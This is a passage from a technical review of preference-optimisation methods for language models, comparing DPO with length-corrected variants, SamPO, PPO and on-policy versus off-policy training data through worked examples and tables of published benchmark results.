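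Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, kept the sum and added a length penalty. They subtracted $\alpha$ per token from the reward in the reinforcement-learning objective and then repeated DPO's algebra, which gives

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta h + \alpha\,(T_w - T_l)\big)$$

The penalty has a plus sign because a larger value inside $\sigma$ gives a pair less weight in training. With $\alpha = 0.01$, a pair starts with a weight of 0.12 if its chosen response is 200 tokens longer than the rejected one, and 0.88 if it is 200 tokens shorter. Under standard DPO, both pairs would start at 0.5.

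SamPO compares equal numbers of tokens. Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, use every token of the shorter response and a random sample of the same size from the longer one:

$$h_{\text{SamPO}} = \sum_{t \in A_w} q_t(y_w) - \sum_{t \in A_l} q_t(y_l), \qquad |A_w| = |A_l| = \min(T_w, T_l)$$

The sets $A_w$ and $A_l$ hold the token positions used. On average, this margin equals $\min(T_w,T_l)\,(\bar q_w - \bar q_l)$, so it has the same sign as the averaged margin, but its scale is closer to that of the sum. Lu and colleagues also tried a version that keeps the per-token part of $h$ derived above and drops the length part. On a 13-billion-parameter model, this version had a length-controlled win rate of 14.5% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 17.6% for SamPO.

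The table applies four of these losses to the worked pair. The weight is the factor that scales the pair's gradient, as in DPO.

| Loss | Settings | Value inside σ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | β = 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| LN-DPO | β = 5 | −0.05 | 0.51 |
| SamPO (on average) | β = 0.1 | −0.20 | 0.55 |
| DPO with length penalty | β = 0.1, α = 0.01 | 2.20 | 0.10 |

LN-DPO and SamPO give this pair slightly more weight than DPO does, because the per-token order is still wrong. The length penalty almost removes the pair from training, because the chosen response is long. A result for one version of "length-corrected DPO" therefore may not hold for another.

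*Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (Li, Huzhang and colleagues, 2025) describes several of these methods as different ways to weight tokens. DPO gives every token a weight of 1. SamPO gives 1 to the sampled tokens and 0 to the rest. LD-DPO gives full weight to tokens up to the length of the shorter response and a fraction of that weight to later tokens. The paper's own method, OTPO, matches tokens across the two responses by the similarity of their internal representations in the model, and gives more weight to tokens with a close match. The weights in each response sum to the length of the shorter response.

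Readers can't reliably tell which loss a paper used from the name it gives. Lu and colleagues list Park's penalty as "Length-normed DPO", though it doesn't normalise anything. Other papers call the penalty R-DPO, a name that Li and colleagues use for a method that handles wrong labels. Djuhera and colleagues state that the DPO objective is "inherently length-normalized", which is true of the software setting they chose but not of the original loss.

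### Training on longer or shorter chosen responses

Lu and colleagues took two subsets of about 27,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback. In one, the chosen response is always longer than the rejected one, and in the other it is always shorter. They trained a 13-billion-parameter model, Tulu 2 after SFT, on each subset with DPO and with SamPO. The scores below are averages over five benchmarks: GSM8K (grade-school math), IFEval (instructions whose fulfilment a program can check), PiQA (physical common sense), MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) and TruthfulQA. Before this training, the model scored 49.69.

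| Training pairs | DPO | SamPO | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen always longer | 50.99 | 50.75 | DPO by 0.24 |
| Chosen always shorter | 40.59 | 49.73 | SamPO by 9.14 |
| Full UltraFeedback | 51.97 | 52.81 | SamPO by 0.84 |

DPO leads SamPO by 0.24 points when the chosen responses are longer, which is too small to count as a win. That lead comes entirely from TruthfulQA, where DPO scored 38.68 and SamPO 36.11. UltraFeedback contains the TruthfulQA questions, so that score is a poor test of either method. Without it, SamPO leads on both subsets, by about 0.3 points when the chosen responses are longer and by 10 when they are shorter. The length gap greatly changed the size of SamPO's advantage but did not convincingly reverse the ranking.

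Training with DPO on the shorter subset lowered the model's average score by nine points, which is much too large a drop to be noise. Its IFEval score fell from 37.17 to 6.00, compared with 33.93 for SamPO, and IFEval accounts for about three-fifths of the difference between the two methods' averages. SamPO also did better on average across the other four benchmarks, but by a much smaller margin.

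This experiment nearly isolates the effect of the length gap, since the starting model, the source dataset and the number of pairs stayed the same. But Lu and colleagues changed the gap by selecting pairs, which could also have changed other properties. For example, prompts on which a shorter response wins may be more factual, or their chosen and rejected responses may come from different models. A better test would shorten or lengthen the responses to a fixed set of prompts without changing their quality. The result also comes from only one model and one dataset.

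### Why shorter chosen responses could hurt DPO

According to Lu and colleagues, DPO overestimates the reward when the chosen response is longer, and these inflated pairs then contribute more to the gradient. The second claim conflicts with DPO's gradient, which weights each pair by $\sigma(-\beta h)$. This weight falls as the margin grows, so a pair with an inflated margin contributes less. The paper's own gradient formula has the same form. Lu and colleagues thank a reader for correcting an error in that formula in an earlier draft, but their explanation still says that large rewards dominate training.

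The first step does not always hold. When the chosen response is longer, the length part of $h$ is positive only if the two average log-ratios sum to more than zero. DPO can lower its loss while making both responses less likely, as long as the rejected one falls further. The length part then becomes negative, as these invented cases show. In all four, the chosen response's average log-ratio is 0.01 higher than the rejected one's, and $\beta$ is 0.1.

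| Average log-ratio, chosen / rejected | Chosen 400 tokens, rejected 200 | Chosen 200 tokens, rejected 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 / 0.01 | h = 6, weight 0.35 | h = 0, weight 0.50 |
| −0.01 / −0.02 | h = 0, weight 0.50 | h = 6, weight 0.35 |

In the second row, pairs with a longer chosen response do get more weight, but this is because their margins are too small, not too large. Whether Lu's conclusion holds for a given run therefore depends on the sign of the log-ratios, which can be recorded during training.

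Token counts may explain the collapse without inflated margins. *Style-Debiased DPO* (Yamamoto and Kawahara, 2026) shows that every pair starts with the same weight. However, the number of tokens the update affects varies between pairs. When the chosen response has 400 tokens and the rejected one has 200, DPO pushes 400 token probabilities up and 200 down. On the subset with shorter chosen responses, it pushes more token probabilities down than up in every pair. The easiest way to lower the loss there may be to make all text like the dataset's less likely, which would be consistent with the model ending up worse than it started. SamPO balances the two counts and avoided the collapse. The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't prove it.

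### The dataset's length gap is a weak predictor of output length

Small length gaps in preference data can precede large increases in the length of a model's answers. Park and colleagues measured two datasets of human judgements. Chosen responses average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7 in HH-RLHF, while the averages in TL;DR are 37.9 and 35.2. Someone checking for length bias would probably not flag either dataset. Yet after DPO, Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, wrote answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. The answers were even longer with a smaller $\beta$, which let the policy drift further from the reference model.

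Park and colleagues then looked at how DPO's implicit reward varied with length. They found little or no relationship on responses from the dataset, but length explained 30–46% of the variation in reward on the trained model's own answers. So the length problem mostly appears on text unlike the training data, and checking margins on held-out pairs from the same dataset could miss it.

The penalty brought average answer lengths close to those of the SFT model. With $\beta$ held fixed, it slightly raised the win rate on HH-RLHF and slightly lowered it on TL;DR, but neither change was statistically significant. When Park and colleagues compared runs with similar answer lengths, the penalised models won by close to 20% on HH-RLHF and 15% on TL;DR. A paper could describe either comparison as "DPO against length-penalised DPO", but its conclusion would depend on which one it used.

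Which algorithm looks best may also depend on when training stops. On HH-RLHF, standard DPO reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were almost twice as long as the SFT model's. The penalised run improved steadily for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate, with answers about half as long.

Lu and colleagues trained the same Pythia model on these two datasets and found a reversal that the length gap doesn't explain. GPT-4 compared each method's answers with the SFT model's on 256 prompts.

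| Method | HH-RLHF, win rate | HH-RLHF, tokens | TL;DR, win rate | TL;DR, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 74.5% | 250 | 61.0% | 54 |
| DPO plus SFT loss | 86.1% | 41 | 45.7% | 41 |
| SimPO | 78.9% | 15 | 33.3% | 32 |
| SamPO | 82.8% | 113 | 65.7% | 70 |

Adding an SFT loss on the chosen response beat plain DPO by 12 points on HH-RLHF and lost to it by 15 on TL;DR. Each difference is more than three standard errors if the prompts are treated as independent trials. SimPO also beat DPO on HH-RLHF and lost to it on TL;DR, but its lead on HH-RLHF is within sampling error. Chosen responses are only a few tokens longer than rejected ones in both datasets, so the reversal must come from something else about the data or the task, which is dialogue in HH-RLHF and summarisation in TL;DR.

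Newer data makes the link between length gap and output length look even weaker. Li and colleagues had two Llama models answer prompts from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, scored the answers with a reward model, and trained each model on its own best and worst answers. Chosen answers were shorter on average than rejected ones in all four resulting datasets.

| Model | Prompts | Mean length gap | Median length gap | Change in answer length after DPO |
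|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | UltraFeedback | −29 | −11 | +14% |
| Llama 3 8B | HelpSteer2 | −24 | −14 | +2% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | UltraFeedback | −91 | −16 | +3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HelpSteer2 | −75 | −30 | −3% |

The mean length gap was negative in both datasets, but the 3-billion-parameter model's answers grew longer with one and shorter with the other. The gap was more negative in the dataset that led to longer answers. The median gap matches the direction of the change for that model, but no simple summary of the gap predicts the larger model's 14% increase in answer length.

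The same experiments weakly suggest that the ranking of SamPO and DPO depends on the dataset. With the 8-billion-parameter model, SamPO beat DPO by 4.0 points of length-controlled win rate on UltraFeedback and lost by 1.0 on HelpSteer2. With the smaller model, SamPO lost on both. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) reports standard errors of about 1.5 points for single models on AlpacaEval 2, so only the 4.0-point lead is large enough to suggest a real difference. For the larger model, the two datasets also have nearly the same length gap but very different sizes, about 60,000 pairs in UltraFeedback and 9,000 in HelpSteer2.

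A strong preference for length reappears in human labels. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, used MultiPref, a dataset with 227 identified annotators. When one response had at least 1.5 times as many words as the other, the longer one won about 73% of the time. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model and an 8-billion-parameter model three times each. The table shows the average number of tokens per answer.

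| Method | 0.5 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| SFT reference | 289 | 310 |
| DPO | 385 | 378 |
| SamPO | 421 | 383 |
| DPO with length penalty | 311 | 317 |

SamPO's answers were longer than DPO's on the small model and about the same length on the large one, which is the opposite of what Lu and colleagues found. A model trained with a loss that treats lengths evenly can still learn from labels that favour long answers.

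Ferrara and colleagues also tested whether each model's implicit reward predicted held-out labels better on pairs with a large difference in length. DPO's reward did better on these pairs by 13 percentage points on the small model and 9 on the large one. For SamPO, the differences were 9 and 6 points. For the penalty with $\alpha = 0.005$, the difference was −4 points on both models. The penalty overcorrected, so the model tended to prefer the shorter response. At the published value of $\alpha = 0.02$, the small model's answers collapsed to 138 tokens. Ferrara and colleagues' own method, BA-DPO, learns the size of the correction from the labels and removed about half of DPO's extra length.

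### Judges that favour long answers

If judges prefer longer answers, a method that makes answers longer can win without making them better. Park and colleagues cite an earlier study of 13-billion-parameter models in which win rates correlated at 0.96 with the number of unique tokens in the answers. Reward models can have the same bias. In Ferrara's 8-billion-parameter runs, which used a reward model as judge, scores rose almost in step with answer length, from 4.9 for the SFT reference to 6.7 for SamPO.

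GPT-4 sometimes prefers short answers. In Lu's HH-RLHF test, SimPO's answers averaged only 15 tokens, but GPT-4 preferred them to the SFT model's 79% of the time. One was just "Sure!", while the dataset's preferred response to the same prompt offered to provide links.

The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 tries to remove the bias with a logistic regression. It models the judge's decision on each question $x$, in simplified form, as

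$$P(\text{win on } x) = \sigma(a + b\,d_x + c_x)$$

where $a$ is the model's general advantage over the baseline, $d_x$ is the scaled difference in length between the two answers, $b$ is the effect of length on the judge, and $c_x$ allows for how hard the question is. After fitting the regression, the benchmark sets $d_x$ to zero for every question and averages the predicted probabilities. Suppose $a = -0.2$, $b = 0.6$, and on a typical question $d_x = 1$ and $c_x = 0$. The model's raw win rate is then about 60% and its length-controlled win rate 45%.

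Adjusting for length estimates how the model would do if its answers were as long as the baseline's, which may require extrapolation if the model's answers are almost always longer. The adjustment also removes the effect of anything that correlates with length, including useful detail.

Adjusting win rates for response length can reverse a ranking by itself. After Li and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on UltraFeedback prompts, DPO had a raw win rate of 51.5% and SamPO 46.3%, but DPO's answers were 20% longer. The length-controlled rates were 48.1% for DPO and 52.2% for SamPO. Both metrics use the same answers and the same judge's decisions, so the length adjustment accounts for the whole reversal. Two human experts compared each model with the starting model on 50 questions and saw little difference between DPO and SamPO. DPO won 46% and 50% of the time, and SamPO won 48% and 46%.

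The cause of another reversal between metrics is less certain. In *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) proposed ComPO, a method for pairs whose two responses have similar log-probabilities. It tries many small random changes to the model's last layer, then updates the layer in the direction of those that make the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely. They used Mistral 7B Instruct to compare DPO on all pairs with DPO on the clearer pairs followed by ComPO on some of the rest.

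| Measure | Plain DPO | DPO and ComPO |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 24.1 | 26.2 (mean of five runs: 25.0) |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 16.7 | 18.3 (mean of five runs: 17.5) |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4 Turbo as judge | 14.4 | 10.5 |
| Arena-Hard, GPT-4.1 as judge | 10.4 | 10.8 (mean of five runs) |
| Average answer length | 513 | 468 |

Plain DPO beats the ComPO variant on Arena-Hard, 14.4 to 10.5, but loses to it on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2. Chen and colleagues suggest that Arena-Hard may favour DPO's longer answers because it doesn't adjust for length, though they note that the numbers don't prove this. The raw AlpacaEval 2 score makes this explanation less likely, because it doesn't adjust for length either and the ComPO variant still won there with shorter answers.

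The headline score for the ComPO variant on length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 is also the best of five runs. Using the mean of those runs cuts its lead from 2.0 points to 0.9, which is within the benchmark's sampling error. The Arena-Hard difference is larger than expected from sampling error, but it disappears when GPT-4.1 is the judge. So the choice of judge seems to matter at least as much here as length.

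Under any of these metrics, shorter answers can also make a correction look better than it is. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), which studies how removing one bias can strengthen another, points out that SamPO's published tests don't separate better answers from shorter ones.

### When longer answers are better

All of these corrections assume that at least part of the preference for length is a mistake, but sometimes a longer answer wins because it explains more or includes a check of the work. Ferrara and colleagues prove that preference labels alone cannot separate bias towards length from its true value. If every annotator has the same bias towards long answers, lowering that bias and raising the true value of length by the same amount leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. Someone therefore has to decide, on grounds other than the data, how much of the preference for length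 the model should learn.

Reasoning tasks provide the clearest case for keeping a length gap. In *Thinking Preference Optimization*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) deliberately paired a long chain of reasoning, as the chosen response, with a short one, as the rejected response. Most of the questions were in mathematics, and in about 8,000 of the roughly 10,000 pairs, both responses reached the same final answer. After DPO on these pairs, a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 55.3% to 57.4%, and its responses grew from about 9,100 tokens to 11,000. The benchmarks have definite correct answers, so a judge's bias toward long responses cannot explain the gain.

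The gain is modest, however. The paper's headline improvement of 8.6% is an average of relative gains and depends heavily on AIME, a contest with only 30 questions. Accuracy on AIME rose from 20.0% to 26.7%, or two more correct answers. When Yang and colleagues applied the same training to a stronger model, AIME accuracy fell from 56.7% to 43.3%, while accuracy on MATH500, a larger set of problems, rose from 87.4% to 91.2%.

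The experiments used only DPO, so it is unknown whether SimPO or LN-DPO would have gained less from the same pairs. The responses in each pair also differed in more than length. DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, wrote the long responses and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote the short ones, so the policy may have learned as much from R1's way of reasoning as from the extra length.

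## Responses written by a different model

Replacing the off-policy responses in a public dataset with the policy's own can raise or lower the policy's score by several points, depending on the model and the task. In direct comparisons, methods that sample from the policy during training usually beat offline ones. Among offline methods, some rankings reverse when the source of the responses changes, but most of these reversals are within sampling error.

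### What an offline loss leaves open

A model's probabilities over all possible responses must add up to one, so when an offline loss lowers the probability of a rejected response, that probability moves to other responses. The loss directly constrains only the few responses in the dataset. If the policy would rarely write those, the loss only weakly constrains most of what the policy does write.

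Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* with three possible responses and a single preference pair, in which response 1 beats response 2.

| | Response 1 | Response 2 | Response 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A policy that minimises DPO's loss | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| PPO's policy | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the policy gives responses 1 and 2 the probabilities $a$ and $b$, DPO's loss on this pair is $\log(1 + (b/a)^\beta)$. The loss is lowest when $b = 0$, for any positive $a$, so a policy that gives response 3 nine times out of ten can fit the data perfectly. PPO can't learn this policy because its KL penalty applies to the policy's own samples and is infinite for a response that the reference model never gives.

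The example shows what DPO's loss permits, but training may not produce it. In a slightly larger simulation with eight prompts and eight responses, DPO did raise the probability of one response outside the data from 0.11 to 0.23.

Moving probability to unseen responses can also be useful. *The Importance of Online Data* (Song, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of three responses with two features each, where the second response lies halfway between the first and the third. If the dataset labels the second as better than the first, training favours the feature that the third has most of. Starting from equal probabilities, the policy might end at 9%, 24% and 67%, so the chosen response loses probability to one outside the data. This is the right outcome if the third response is the best. DPO relies on such generalisation whenever the dataset lacks the best responses.

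### Coverage

Song and colleagues make the idea of coverage precise through the ratio between a policy's probability for a response and the reference model's:

$$\max_{x,y} \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C$$

The coverage conditions use the reference model in place of the dataset because they assume that it wrote the responses. They require a policy's probability for any response to be at most $C$ times the reference model's. Global coverage applies this limit to every possible policy. If the reference model gives a response a probability of 0.001, $C$ must then be at least 1,000, because some policy could give that response a probability of 1. Local coverage applies the limit only to policies within a given KL divergence of the reference model.

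The argument that DPO needs global coverage starts from the generous assumption that DPO's implicit reward is accurate on average over responses drawn from the reference model, with a mean squared error of $\varepsilon$. Errors on responses that the reference model rarely generates barely affect this average. But DPO's implicit reward is computed from the policy's own probabilities, so a policy that overrates a rare response also generates it too often. Song and colleagues prove that without global coverage, a policy can satisfy the accuracy assumption and still be infinitely far from the reference model in KL divergence. With global coverage, the policy falls short of the best achievable objective by at most order $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$.

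Online reinforcement learning uses a reward model trained on the same data, which can make the same mistakes. But developers usually clip or normalise its scores, so that they stay between some $-R$ and $R$. No policy can then gain more than $2R$ in reward over the reference model. If a policy's penalty, $\beta$ times its KL divergence, exceeded $2R$, it would score worse than the untrained model. The best policy must therefore satisfy

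$$\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}$$

With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20. Policies beyond that limit don't matter, so local coverage is enough.

The theorem is hard to apply to real models. A language model gives every response some probability, so global coverage always holds for some $C$, but that $C$ is enormous. A 300-token response with an average log-probability of −0.5 per token has a total probability of $e^{-150}$, so a policy that always gave it would have a ratio of $e^{150}$. Song and colleagues also note that the local constant can be very large. Because they assume that the reference model wrote the data, DPO is at a disadvantage in their result even without a source-model mismatch. Responses from other models would increase that disadvantage.

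Their experiment is more informative about practice. It tests HyPO, which keeps DPO's loss on the dataset and adds only the missing KL penalty, applied to responses sampled from the policy. These responses need no labels. On TL;DR with Pythia 2.8B, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5% and DPO 44.4%, averaged over three runs. HyPO also stayed closer to the reference model, with a KL divergence of 49 against DPO's 69. With Llama 3 8B and UltraFeedback, HyPO led by 2.3 points of length-controlled win rate, only about one standard error. The order of the two methods was the same on both datasets.

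### DPO and PPO on mismatched data

Xu and colleagues used SafeRLHF to test the effect of mismatch. Their labels favoured the more helpful response when both were safe, and the safer one otherwise. They started from Llama 2 7B after SFT on Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and suspected that SafeRLHF's responses were too unlike what this model had learned to write. So they repeated the training after further SFT on SafeRLHF's safe responses, using the new model as both starting point and reference. They measured safety and helpfulness with separate evaluation models.

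| Training | Safety rate | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| SFT on Alpaca only | 41.6% | −2.62 |
| DPO | 55.4% | −4.19 |
| DPO after SFT on safe responses | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| The same, without pairs that share a safety label | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.5% | 1.69 |
| PPO after SFT on safe responses | 99.6% | 4.47 |

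The extra SFT raised DPO's safety rate by 16.4 points. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the smaller mismatch, but part of it probably comes from imitating safe text. Their final results list an SFT model with a safety rate of 52.1%, apparently the one trained on safe responses. If so, SFT alone contributed 10.5 of the 16.4 points, and the gain from DPO itself grew from 13.8 points to 19.7. PPO stayed ahead, but its lead on safety shrank from 44 points to 28.

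Iterative DPO removed PPO's lead on safety. In each round, the current model wrote new responses, a learned reward model labelled them, and DPO trained on the resulting pairs, with the previous round's model as the reference. After two rounds, the safety rate was 99.7%, slightly above PPO's. Helpfulness barely changed, and PPO stayed far ahead on it. Judged on safety alone, DPO would therefore appear much worse than PPO when trained on the dataset's responses, but equal to it when trained on the policy's own.

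On harder programming problems, DPO did badly even with samples from the policy. Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama 34B on competition problems from CodeContest. After SFT, the model solved 15.2% of the test problems. PPO raised this to 22.4%, while iterative DPO lowered it to 3.2%. DPO on the dataset's own correct and incorrect programs lowered it to zero, and the model often wrote meaningless code. The labels came from test cases and were almost perfectly accurate, so wrong labels can't explain the failure.

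PPO's lead also depended on tuning. On the introductory problems of APPS, another programming benchmark, the same model scored 38.6% after SFT, 34.2% with iterative DPO and 44.4% with well-tuned PPO. PPO with a small batch and none of the later refinements scored 18.0%, below both SFT and iterative DPO.

### When sampling from the policy helps

PPO and DPO differ in both their losses and the responses they train on. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, removed the difference in losses by using IPO's loss for both online and offline training. The offline version trained on the dataset's responses. The online version trained on responses that the current policy had just written, with labels from a preference model. The preference model was trained on the same dataset, so the online version had no extra human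 judgements to learn from.

The comparison of the online and offline versions covered four datasets: TL;DR summarisation, the helpfulness and harmlessness parts of HH-RLHF, and votes from Chatbot Arena. Because the two versions drift from the SFT model at different rates, their win rates were compared at equal KL divergence. The online version generally did better at a given divergence and reached a higher peak on all four datasets. The size of its lead depended on the dataset, and was larger on summarisation and helpfulness than on the other two. More careful tuning can't explain the lead, because the online version used one fixed set of hyperparameters while the offline results came from a search over many.

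Tang and colleagues found that neither the offline dataset's narrower coverage nor its lower-quality responses convincingly explained the difference between online and offline methods. Offline training did improve when the responses in the dataset came from a policy close to the starting policy. The offline policies were better than the online ones at classifying which response in a pair was preferred, but they wrote worse responses, so accuracy on held-out pairs is a poor way to choose between an online and an offline method.

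Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) found in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* that sampling new responses from the policy during training helped most when the reference model gave the best responses low probability. They studied toy problems with a few discrete choices, synthetic language tasks and full-scale training on datasets including UltraFeedback. When the best responses start out unlikely, each round of training makes the better samples more common, and the next round can produce still better ones near them, whereas the responses in a fixed dataset don't change as the policy does.

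The same study, by Tajwar and colleagues, separates methods that actively lower the probability of bad responses, such as DPO and PPO, from those that only imitate good ones. Lowering the probability of bad responses helped most when the preference data lay far from what the reference model would write. When the best responses were already likely under the reference model, offline imitation could work well. This may explain why DPO beats imitation on one dataset but not on another. In the second case, the practical advice would change because imitation would be good enough and take less compute, but the ranking of the two methods would not reverse.

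### The policy's own responses can be worse training data

Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* that the policy's own responses helped one model but hindered another. They used UltraFeedback's prompts with either its existing responses or new ones from the policy. The same ranking model, PairRM, labelled both sets. They trained each model with DPO for one or two rounds, covering every combination of the two datasets, then repeated the experiment with SLiC-HF. SLiC-HF uses no reference model. Its loss penalises pairs in which the chosen response's log-probability doesn't exceed the rejected one's by a fixed amount, and it includes an SFT term.

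The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. Llama 3 is the released 8B Instruct model, and Zephyr is a 7B model after SFT only.

| Training responses | Llama 3, DPO | Llama 3, SLiC-HF | Zephyr, DPO | Zephyr, SLiC-HF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 24.6 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 27.7 | 28.9 | 20.8 | 17.7 |
| Own | 34.0 | 31.1 | 13.7 | 15.3 |
| UltraFeedback, then UltraFeedback | 27.8 | 28.2 | 23.8 | 21.6 |
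| UltraFeedback, then own | 40.6 | 12.7 | 33.3 | 25.3 |
| Own, then UltraFeedback | 36.4 | 32.6 | 22.2 | 19.8 |
| Own, then own | 44.5 | 39.5 | 19.2 | 19.9 |

After one round of DPO, Llama 3 scored 6 points higher when trained on its own responses than on UltraFeedback's, while Zephyr scored 7 points lower. A round of training on their own responses made two smaller models, Phi-2 and Qwen2.5 1.5B, worse.

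Sun and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two stages. A weak model rarely writes good responses, so it learns more about the labeller's preferences from varied text by other models. Once it writes reasonably well, it gains more from high-quality responses. To separate the effects of variety and quality from that of authorship, they trained Zephyr on responses from Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. Zephyr scored 13.5, almost the same as with its own responses and far below its 20.8 with UltraFeedback. At that stage, variety seems to have mattered more than either quality or authorship. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round added 12.5 points with Zephyr's own responses, 8.6 with Llama 3's and 3.0 with UltraFeedback's.

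They also propose a test to run before training. PairRM compares the policy's responses with the dataset's on the same prompts, and if the policy wins more than half of the comparisons, its own responses should be the better training data. (The formula printed in the paper gives the dataset's share of wins, but only the policy's share fits the reported scores.) Llama 3 won 62% of comparisons, Zephyr 40% and Phi-2 23%. With DPO, the test picked the better source in eight of nine cases. It failed for Zephyr after a round of training on its own responses, when Zephyr won 58% of comparisons but still gained more from UltraFeedback.

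Most of these results concern the value of the data, but the table also shows two reversals between DPO and SLiC-HF, and it comes close to isolating the effect of the response source. With Llama 3, SLiC-HF led DPO by 1.2 points on UltraFeedback's responses and trailed it by 3.0 on the model's own. With Zephyr, SLiC-HF trailed DPO by 3.0 points on UltraFeedback's responses and led it by 1.6 on the model's own. Two rounds on the same source ranked the algorithms in the same order as one round.

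If each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points, the change in the lead after one round is less than two standard errors for either model. The second rounds continue from the same trained models, so they aren't independent confirmation. The two reversals are also in opposite directions, so even if both are real, they don't support a rule about which loss suits off-policy data.

The order of the sources produced the largest difference between the losses. When Llama 3 trained on UltraFeedback's responses and then on its own, DPO reached 40.6, while SLiC-HF fell to 12.7. The gap could reflect a real difference between the losses or one failed run.

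### Task and safety effects

In *SIMPLEMIX*, Li and Khashabi (2025) found that on-policy data worked better for reasoning tasks such as mathematics and coding, while off-policy data worked better for creative writing and personal recommendations. Mixing the two beat DPO on either source alone by an average of 6.0 points on AlpacaEval 2. It also beat more complex ways of combining them, including HyPO, by an average of 3.1 points. Because a simple change of data outscored a modified algorithm, a comparison that gave each method its own data mixture could easily credit the algorithm for a gain that came from the data. The experiments don't show a reversal between algorithms on fixed data.

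Mixing sources can harm safety training. *More is Less* (2025) compared ways of building preference pairs for DPO and measured how well the trained models resisted jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. Models trained on their own responses consistently resisted jailbreaks better than models whose data included responses from people or other models. Safety was particularly poor when the chosen response came directly from a stronger model.

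Training loss fell quickly on those mixed datasets even though safety was poor. *More is Less* suggests that the models learned superficial patterns. If a strong model wrote every chosen response and the policy wrote every rejected one, the policy can lower its loss by learning the strong model's style. UltraFeedback's chosen and rejected responses both come from several models, which may be why varied sources helped Zephyr. Scores on general tasks stayed similar across the datasets, so a comparison without a safety test would have missed the safety problem. The finding concerns only DPO, so it is evidence about the data but not about how DPO ranks against other methods.

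### SimPO's Base and Instruct settings

Meng and colleagues compared nine methods on existing UltraFeedback responses (the Base setting) and on responses from the starting model itself (the Instruct setting). R-DPO is their name for DPO with Park's length penalty. RRHF and CPO both use no reference model and add an SFT term, but RRHF compares average log-probabilities while CPO compares sums. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with ranks in brackets.

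| Method | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | 21.5 (1) | 32.1 (1) | 22.0 (1) | 44.7 (1) |
| R-DPO | 17.4 (2) | 27.3 (2) | 17.6 (3) | 41.1 (2) |
| DPO | 15.1 (3) | 26.8 (3) | 18.2 (2) | 40.3 (3) |
| ORPO | 14.7 (4) | 24.5 (5=) | 12.2 (7) | 28.5 (8) |
| KTO | 13.1 (5) | 24.5 (5=) | 14.2 (5) | 33.1 (5) |
| IPO | 11.8 (6) | 20.3 (9) | 14.4 (4) | 35.6 (4) |
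| RRHF | 11.6 (7) | 25.3 (4) | 12.1 (8) | 31.3 (6) |
| SLiC-HF | 10.9 (8) | 24.1 (7) | 12.3 (6) | 26.9 (9) |
| CPO | 9.8 (9) | 23.8 (8) | 10.8 (9) | 28.9 (7) |

The top three methods are the same in every column. Of the 36 possible pairs among the nine methods, 5 reverse order between Base and Instruct with Mistral, and 6 do with Llama 3. None of these 11 reversals has a gap of at least two standard errors in both settings. IPO falls from sixth to ninth with Mistral, but it trails the eighth-placed method by only 3.5 points.

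KTO scores higher than IPO in both Mistral columns of this table, and IPO scores higher in both Llama 3 columns, so their order doesn't change between settings for either model. It does reverse in *ConfPO* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2025). Yoon and colleagues retrained SimPO but reused Meng's released models for the other eight methods, and they scored the models with a different version of the AlpacaEval judge.

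| Judge | Mistral Base | Mistral Instruct | Llama 3 Base | Llama 3 Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | KTO by 1.3 | KTO by 4.2 | IPO by 0.2 | IPO by 2.5 |
| Yoon and colleagues | IPO by 0.4 | KTO by 4.5 | KTO by 2.2 | IPO by 1.9 |

Under the second judge, the order of IPO and KTO reverses in both model families, with IPO overtaking KTO in one and KTO overtaking IPO in the other. The trained models are the same, so the reversals come from the change of evaluation. Yoon and colleagues report standard deviations of 1.1 to 1.7 points for the trained models' win rates, so the 4.5-point lead is about two standard errors and the other three leads are at most about one.

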